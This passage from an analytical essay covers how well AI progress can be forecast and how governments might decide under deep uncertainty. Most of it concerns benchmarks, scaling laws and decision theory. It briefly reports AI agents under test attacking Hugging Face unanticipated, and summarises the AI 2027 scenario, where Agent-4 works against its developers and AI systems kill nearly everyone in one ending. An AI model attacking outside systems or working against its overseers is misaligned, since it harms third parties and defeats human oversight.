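If lock-in is possible, the distant outcome may be easier to describe than the path to it. Someone who drops a marble into a bowl can't predict every bounce but knows that it will come to rest at the bottom. But there may be many possible stable outcomes. Finnveden and his co-authors argued that lock-in would become technically possible, which doesn't establish whether it will happen or whose values would prevail. If AI systems and their human opponents face the endless contest that Boudry expects, nobody's values may last.

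### Conditions, detail and today's concepts

All these predictions depend on conditions. An engineer's prediction that a bridge will stand also depends on its load staying below a certain limit, but engineers can measure the load. Nobody can yet measure whether a future system will have a stable goal or whether one institution will overcome all its rivals. Hanson's wage argument requires competition, while the argument for lock-in requires an institution that competitors can't displace. A forecaster who doesn't know which to expect has two quite different descriptions of the future. She might learn more as the time approaches, for example from whether the leading company is pulling away from the others.

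The predictions are also coarse. A superintelligence that expands into space at half the speed of light might take flourishing human communities with it or might have killed everyone first, and Landauer's limit applies in both cases. Hanson's prediction about wages is more useful because it implies that people's welfare would depend heavily on what they own and how governments share the wealth. If correct, it is the kind of fact that would refute the strong reading.

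The objection that predictions depend on today's concepts is harder to answer, because nobody can list the concepts that people still lack. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years. He assumed that its heat came from matter falling together under gravity, but he allowed for "sources now unknown to us". Nuclear fusion turned out to be one, and the Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. The discovery of fusion did not overturn the law of conservation of energy, on which he had relied, but it showed that his list of possible energy sources was incomplete.

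Predictions about AI may fail in the same way. The second law of thermodynamics will probably survive whatever a superintelligence discovers, so Landauer's limit on erasing bits probably will too. The track hypothesis is much less secure because it depends on a nearly complete list of the values that might win. The prediction of convergent instrumental goals is somewhere in between, because it doesn't require such a list but assumes that future systems will have goals in roughly today's sense of the word.

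## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can check predictions about the distant outcome yet, but researchers have been forecasting AI progress since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check many of their forecasts. Some overestimated the pace of progress and others underestimated it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty for one to beat the champion in a match. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the score was 50%. Forecasts of overall progress have been more accurate than these predictions about single skills, at least over a year or two.

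### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are a poor basis for a long trend, because a test that is hard enough for today's models would have defeated those of 2023 completely. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles Elo ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents:

expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

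*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates these values together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, if other models' scores link the tests they did take.

The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Past scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

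Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, although its pre-2023 data are very uncertain. It later estimated the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

Growth since then has been steady. A straight line through the scores of o1-mini (137 in September 2024) and GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) reaches 162.4 on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The match is this close partly by luck. A line that starts from o1 instead, released in December 2024, gives 159.6, which is just within Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5.

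But extending the earlier trend of 8 points a year from April 2024 would have given a forecast of about 145, which is too low by nearly the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The trend predicted scores well until developers found a new way to improve their models, and no one could have told from the earlier scores when that would happen.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in human working time, which is easier to interpret than points on an index. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

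1. Experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so they resemble a freelancer's first assignment more than an experienced employee's normal work. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another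 third.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
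| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

Since 2024, the horizon doubled every 89 days on the new tasks, compared with every 109 days on the old ones. At those rates, it would grow about seventeenfold in a year on the new tasks and about tenfold on the old ones. Most of the difference came from the choice of tasks.

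METR then ran out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR (2026) described the 228-task set as nearly saturated in its progress report for February. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. For several months, METR could tell that the best models had very long horizons but could not tell how long they were.

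In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as an evaluation of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some abilities but that models were weaker on tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

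Statisticians have also questioned whether equal proportional increases in human time mean equal increases in difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the January tasks and found that those taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than those taking two. Lengthening the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. We can be more confident about how fast the horizon is growing than about how long it is. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

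Records of actual research suggest that a long horizon on METR's tasks overstates what models can do at work. In a November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, which are much shorter than 16 hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

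In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's time horizon greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. The first claim is convincing, but the second relies on data from only June to October. OpenAI's figures for the longer period show success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

### Steady losses and sudden skills

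AI developers have one quantity that they can predict very well. Training loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token of text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of more than 400 training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The first term remains however large the model is, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, which gives

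1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94.

Making both the model and its training data ten times larger requires about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) describes how engineers accurately predicted that model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

The loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, so an engineer who knows it will be 1.81 still can't tell whether the model will be able to find a security flaw.

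Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called a skill emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, in which scores stayed near zero or chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose abruptly.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right is p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is p^10:

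| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The left column improves gradually, while the right column seems to jump. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two ways of scoring. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared.

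This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. Someone who needs a working program can't use one that is 90% correct, so the right-hand column is the one that matters to her. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a certain level, even with gradual scoring. Forecasters can sometimes predict a jump. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) trained smaller models further on the task, which makes the skill appear earlier, and used the results to predict the skill in models with up to four times the computing power.

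These methods work best on familiar tasks and for short extrapolations. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier studies in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the pattern.

Many forecasters in 2025 and 2026 therefore extended a broad measure such as METR's horizon, then estimated what level of it corresponds to the skill they cared about. The second step relies heavily on judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that AI this capable would need a horizon of three years at 80% reliability, but he lowered his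 estimate to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months.

By August the same forecasters were looking for a better measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and three doublings of that gain would make them five times as fast. This speedup is closer to what they wanted to predict, but measuring it depends on people's reports of their own productivity, which are often too high.

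### Scoring named forecasts

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed. In the same essay, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, but few people would say they had them in 2023. A 25-year range is too wide to be much use for planning, but Vinge deserves some credit for choosing a period in which the question became serious.

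In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027*, a scenario detailed enough to check against events, in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. On quantitative measures, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a predicted year of progress would take about 18 months. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. By July 2026 they had raised the 65% estimate to about 75%, a figure that another way of averaging would have given from the start. They were grading their own work, but both estimates mean that progress was slower than they had predicted.

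In November the same group found an error in the other direction. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic, and of AI's share in it, imply an AI-driven speed-up of roughly 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now expect AI systems that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

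These two results are compatible, because models could have been less capable than the scenario predicted even if AI sped up research at one company sooner than it predicted. But the second result depends entirely on METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of an intelligence explosion who thought the published version was "missing too much" to settle the matter.

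Other well-informed forecasters were also too cautious. thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster at METR wrote that the software engineering predictions she had made in January for all of 2026 seemed much too conservative a month later.

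Panels have tended to underestimate AI progress too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. In 2025 it reported on their short-range predictions. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the progress that AI made on the MATH benchmark, and the AI experts 21.4%.

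One surprise of this kind is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 9% chance happen about one time in eleven. Several in the same direction are stronger evidence, although the errors are not independent because progress on different mathematics tests has common causes. The institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

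Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers. Nobody can score its best-known AI forecasts in the ordinary way yet, because the events they predict haven't happened. In early 2022, the median predicted date for a "weakly general" AI system, one that passes a particular set of tests, was around 2042. By that summer it had moved to about 2028, and in July 2026 the site's question list gave August 2028.

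The way a forecast changes can reveal a mistake before the outcome is known. A forecaster who uses all her evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way she will change her mind, because if she could, she should change it now. The volunteers' forecast fell by about 14 years within months, which suggests that they had been slow to account for progress already under way. It has been relatively stable since then, which is mildly reassuring. But the median for a more demanding definition of general AI is October 2032, so the forecast date still depends heavily on which tests the question includes.

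### Forecasts over decades

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political judgement, collected tens of thousands of predictions from experts over about 20 years. He found that their accuracy declined towards chance for events around five years away. Accuracy declines faster for some subjects than for others, so this finding doesn't necessarily mean that people can't predict what a self-improvement loop will lead to by 2040.

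In a study published in 2023, Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues examined predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than other experts did, but they had no such advantage on borders. Tetlock and his colleagues chose things that change slowly to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, and AI is a much less favourable subject because it changes quickly.

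Forecasts of technology offer a closer comparison. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of experts assess the list in 2002. The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributed the higher rate in those fields to steady improvement in the underlying technology, which forecasters could extrapolate without knowing how engineers would achieve it.

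Forecasts of human-level AI have a worse record, partly because nobody knows how far any trend must go to reach it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when it would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs. In general, few long-range forecasts can be scored, because most are too vague, give no probabilities or have not yet come due.

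### Forecasts from a period of human-led research

Nearly all of these forecasts concern years in which people chose the research questions and did most of the work. The seven-month doubling time, for example, comes from a period when laboratories were quickly adding staff and chips. Progress in a self-improvement loop could have different causes, so an accurate forecast of what human researchers will achieve is weak evidence of what AI systems doing the research would achieve.

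METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing to a test, but it covers only one company over about a year, with people still in charge. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". If they do, data from the next few years will be more relevant than the previous 70 years of data.

Forecasters have mostly predicted the pace of progress and the test scores of later AI systems, because those questions have clear answers. They have made far fewer predictions about what those systems will do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' developers had not anticipated the attack. No forecast of the eventual outcome can be checked yet.

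Even if the loop were fully automated, there would be little evidence at first of whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. If capability took three months to double the first time, the second doubling would take about 3.4 months at r = 0.8 and 2.6 months at r = 1.2, and nobody can yet measure progress accurately enough to tell the two apart.

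## Making decisions when foresight is partial

Governments and companies have to act before anyone can measure progress that accurately. A government could slow a self-improvement loop by limiting the computing power companies give to AI systems doing research, or speed it up by subsidising chips. If it does neither, the companies set the pace. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can have good grounds for such a choice, because its effects over the coming centuries may matter far more than the effects people can foresee. They call this cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds to judge whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

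### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used the problem to argue that consequences are a poor guide to what people should do. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who was an ancestor of Hitler.

Even trivial acts can have large effects that are hard to foresee. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of both people's journeys, so they hold up some passers-by for a few seconds. Some passers-by will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. They have a different child, whose actions over a lifetime will matter more than helping one person across the road.

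These effects grow over time, because the different child has different descendants and affects more people in each generation. They also don't cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract 1 at random, the total will typically be about 100 away from zero.

Greaves nevertheless thinks that this kind of ignorance, simple cluelessness, is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probabilities, so they cancel out, and the benefit to the old lady determines which act has the higher expected value.

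Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If we know nothing about a book's colour, we could give "red" a probability of 1/2, because the book is either red or not red, or 1/10, because it could be any of ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true, since doctors need one to interpret medical trials. Her reply is convincing in the old lady's case because each story has an exact mirror image.

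Complex cluelessness, which is harder to dismiss, arises when people have reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects from an action but no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the children's lives it saves, but saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and by influencing how many children families have. These further effects may outweigh the direct benefit, and there are reasonable arguments both that they are good and that they are bad. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated aren't symmetrical, so nobody can simply assign each side a probability of one half.

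A government deciding whether to slow a self-improvement loop can ignore the fact that doing so will change which engineers meet and which children they have. It must consider that slowing the loop would give people more time to test successor systems, give less careful foreign companies time to catch up, and delay medical discoveries. There is no agreed way to weigh these effects against each other.

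Greaves suggests that people in this position should use several probability assignments instead of one. Suppose slowing the loop has the higher expected value under some of a minister's assignments, and speeding it up does under others. A liberal rule permits an option unless another is better under every assignment, so it permits both. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other is better under any assignment, so it forbids both. The minister therefore can't use either rule to choose between them.

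### Possibilities on nobody's list

In these examples, people can name the possibilities. Unawareness means some possibilities haven't occurred to anyone, as nuclear fusion hadn't occurred to William Thomson when he estimated the Sun's age. A government could weigh testing time, foreign competition and delayed cures, and still miss the most important effect because it depends on a technology no one has invented.

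DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that unawareness undermines every attempt to choose acts by their total consequences:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial, altruistic grounds, people need reason to think that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If people understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason.
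3. People do understand the total consequences of any two acts too coarsely.
4. Therefore nobody can justify preferring any act to another on these grounds.

One objection is that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that discovering one new effect should change what people expect of those they haven't discovered. For example, a minister who keeps finding ways a slowdown could backfire should suspect there are more.

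Another objection is that people make ordinary decisions well without knowing every possibility. DiGiovanni accepts this but points out that people in such cases usually understand how things work or have a record of success. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) responds that it is unclear at what point understanding becomes too coarse for people to trust their best guess.

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. Someone may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them, and West argues that people can estimate how much they are missing. This describes a chess player quite well, because she knows all the rules, but not Thomson, who lacked facts about atoms that no amount of thinking could have supplied.

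These replies were part of a wider debate. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that an essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum in August drew 76 replies to DiGiovanni. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that people can rule out some options even if they can't settle on one set of probabilities. Suppose a minister takes two probability assignments seriously, and the options have these expected values:

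| Option | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the loop | 10 | 0 |
| Speed it up | 0 | 10 |
| Half-measure | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between slowing and speeding up | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss beats the half-measure under both assignments, so the minister has a reason to reject the half-measure. Thornley also suggested choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one assignment. One judge considered this very weak support for an option, since staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one assignment but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

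Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed a score for how strongly the evidence favours one option over another. The score is the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value, divided by half the ranges' combined width. If the expected value of slowing the loop lies between −2 and 10, and that of speeding it up between −6 and 6, the midpoints are 4 and 0. The score is then 4/(6 + 6), or about 0.33, in favour of slowing. A judge objected that the ends of such ranges are too vague for the score to help much. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, said none of the essays had significantly changed their minds.

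DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to people who try to weigh the consequences for everyone, everywhere and for all time, and he accepts that honesty and compassion can still guide them. A regulator with a legal duty to protect citizens from foreseeable harm doesn't need to settle what is best for everyone for all time, but a minister who justifies a policy by its benefits to all future generations does need to answer DiGiovanni's argument.

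### Near-term grounds and lasting effects

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay replying to Lenman, argues that saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, and that ignorance about the distant future doesn't change this. Similarly, a government has good near-term grounds for testing whether a new model can break into hospital computers, whatever the world will be like in a thousand years.

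Some philosophers have developed this idea into a method called bracketing, which bases decisions on the consequences that people are not clueless about. It doesn't always give a clear answer. One competition judge noted that giving to a bednet charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it's unclear whether the good outweighs the bad. Even in the near term, a slower loop might prevent cyberattacks but also delay treatments that would save lives. Near-term consequences can therefore justify a particular precaution much more easily than a particular speed for the loop.

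Influencing the distant future depends heavily on how long an effect lasts. The passers-by's children have effects that never fade, but a later government can repeal a deliberate improvement such as a better law. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), models this with nullifying events, after which it no longer matters whether an earlier effort succeeded. For instance, a war that destroys civilisation would cancel the benefit of having prevented an earlier catastrophe. If such events happen at an average rate of h per year, the chance that an effect survives t years is e^(−ht). At a rate of 1% a year, an effect has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

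Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research to prevent a catastrophic pandemic might slightly raise the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years. If humanity then stays on Earth at a constant size, the expected value of the research is roughly

p × V / h

1. V is the value of civilisation per year, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion years of healthy life.
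2. p is the increase in the probability of survival. Tarsney assumes that if people devoted all their work for a thousand years to survival, they would raise the probability by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 0.01 × 2 × 10^−12, or 2 × 10^−14.
3. The expected value is therefore 1.2 × 10^−4 / h years of healthy life.
4. This exceeds 10,000 only if h is below 1.2 × 10^−8, or about one nullifying event every 83 million years.

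This condition is very demanding. If humanity instead spreads through space, V grows roughly with the cube of time, and the research is better as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. Tarsney deliberately chose a low value for p. If p were 10^−10 and a civilisation on Earth produced 100 times as much value, the research would be better even if nullifying events happened at a rate of 0.6% a year.

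Decisions about a self-improvement loop could affect the world for much longer than most policies do if the loop led to lock-in, because events that nullify their effects would then be very rare. Tarsney notes that some institutions or values may settle into states they rarely leave, and that people who knew in advance which ones would do so could influence them while they were still changeable.

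But a lasting effect may not be good. Tarsney's calculation assumes that the research makes a better state more likely, whereas a minister may not know whether slowing the loop makes a good lock-in more or less likely. The model therefore addresses fading effects but not complex cluelessness. Tarsney also warns that when people allow for their uncertainty about the model's numbers, the case for the long term may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

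### Planning with more than one scenario

Planners who doubt any single forecast can write several detailed stories about the future and ask how a decision would turn out in each. Herman Kahn helped develop this method, scenario planning, for military strategy in the 1950s. The oil company Shell later adopted it and used it to consider a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973.

*AI 2027* is a story that works forwards from the present. Its team wrote about one period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They based the story on separate forecasts of computing power, the pace of AI research, AI systems' goals and computer security. They also drew on about 25 exercises in which people acted as governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

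In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to help develop the next. By late 2027, these systems have sped up its research about 50-fold. Its researchers then find evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, the company continues, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and replaces Agent-4 with systems that people can monitor more easily. Humans survive, but a small committee holds enormous power.

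The two endings let readers study the same decision from the same starting point. The writers recommended neither course of action, and some of them thought AI would probably progress more slowly than in the story. They mainly wanted to make a vague expectation specific enough for people to criticise, and they offered prizes for alternative scenarios.

In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science developed five scenarios for 2030 rather than following one chain of events. The scenarios combined different answers to five uncertain questions: how capable AI would be, who would control access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would cooperate. In one, "AI Disappoints", capabilities improve only modestly, investors lose interest and many businesses struggle to benefit. AI capabilities have already exceeded those in that scenario, but it helped planners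 consider what they would waste if progress stalled.

Suppose a ministry plans to spend two years training 200 inspectors to examine AI models. In *AI 2027*, the loop might finish before the inspectors are trained. In "AI Disappoints", many of them would have little to do. A smaller team that the ministry could expand within weeks would work better in both scenarios, and the ministry can see this without deciding which is more likely.

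The main danger is that a detailed story feels more probable than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group put the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47%. The second estimate should have been lower, because an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could have led to a suspension.

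Every added detail makes a story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). *AI 2027* has many more steps, and when its creators graded their predictions, they found that some early steps had come later than predicted. A plan based on a scenario can still be useful if events reach the same problem by a different path, but readers shouldn't judge how likely that problem is by how easily they can picture the story. Comparing scenarios helps, as long as readers don't assume that two scenarios must be equally likely or that the truth must lie halfway between them.

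### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. If they agree on the outcomes but not the probabilities, they can still compare their options. Suppose a government can prepare for fast AI progress or wait. Preparing leads to a loss of 1 if progress is slow and 2 if it is fast. Waiting leads to no loss if progress is slow and a loss of 10 if it is fast.

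The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best choice the government could have made if it had known the outcome. The difference in losses is the regret. If progress is fast, for example, a government that waited loses 10 instead of 2, so its regret is 8.

| Option | Loss if slow | Loss if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast |
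|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The rule favours the option with the smallest maximum regret. This is preparing, whose greatest regret is 1, compared with 8 for waiting.

A government willing to use probabilities can compare expected losses instead. If the chance of fast progress is p, preparing has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p, and waiting has an expected loss of 10p. Preparing is better if 10p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is greater than 1/9. An official who puts the chance at 15% and another who puts it at 80% can therefore agree to prepare.

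These results depend on which options the government has listed. Suppose it adds a third option, subsidising the loop without any precautions, which gains 9 if progress is slow and loses 20 if it is fast. The regrets become:

| Option | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Subsidise | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The rule now favours waiting, even though it rejects the new option and the losses from waiting and preparing haven't changed. This is a serious weakness, because anyone who can add an option to the list can influence the decision without expecting the government to choose that option. Expected value doesn't have this problem, since preparing still beats waiting whenever p is above 1/9, but it would now favour the subsidy unless p were above about 36%.

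The choice also depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose the government has only its original two options, but its emergency powers to control a fast loop might allow a small group to seize control of the country. If that happened, preparing would lead to a loss of 30, while waiting would still lead to a loss of 10. The greatest regret from preparing is then 20, so minimax regret favours waiting. If the chance of fast progress without a seizure of power is 20%, expected value favours preparing only if the chance of a seizure is below about 4%. A government that never thought of this outcome could follow either rule correctly and still make the wrong choice. No decision rule can remove this unawareness, but asking a plan's opponents to add outcomes to the list may reduce it.

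Analysts can also test a plan against many assumptions and look for those under which it fails. In the earlier growth example, a safety plan that takes a year to put in place would be ready before the tenth doubling of capability if the returns to research effort, r, were 1 or 1.2, but not if r were 1.9. The government doesn't have to agree on the value of r to see that it should find out whether it could put the plan in place in six months.

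### Keeping options open, and when delay closes them

Putting off an irreversible decision until people know more can be valuable, even for someone who cares only about the average result. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 in a discussion of natural land, which a developer can build on later but can't easily restore.

Publishing an AI model is similar, because its developer can't recall the copies. Suppose that publishing a particular model has an 85% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 15% chance of causing a loss of 40. Publishing now has an expected value of

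0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5.

If the company can instead spend six months and a cost of 1 on tests that show for certain whether the model is dangerous, it will publish only a safe one. The expected value rises to

0.85 × 10 − 1 = 7.5.

If the tests detect only half of dangerous models, the figure is 4.5. If they detect none, it is 1.5, so the company would have done better to publish immediately. A delay is valuable only if people learn from it and can still act on what they learn.

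DiGiovanni suggests that people who accept much of his argument but still think some cautious acts are justified might save their resources until the situation is clearer. Saved money keeps many options open, but it may buy much less influence after AI systems have rapidly advanced their own development than before.

Other people may also remove the options that a company keeps open by waiting. If a competitor might make the company's model worthless during the six months of reliable testing, waiting is better only if the chance of this is below about 59%. If competitors would publish an equally dangerous model anyway, the delay wouldn't prevent the harm. Similarly, a pause in training could leave people less time to respond if companies kept buying chips, because they might then resume with enough computing power to progress faster than before.

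The loop could also move too fast for a government that waits for proof. Suppose that, in the same growth example, a regulator acts only after capability has doubled three times. It would then have about nine months before the tenth doubling if r is 1.2, but about one month if r is 1.9 and the growth equation holds for that long.

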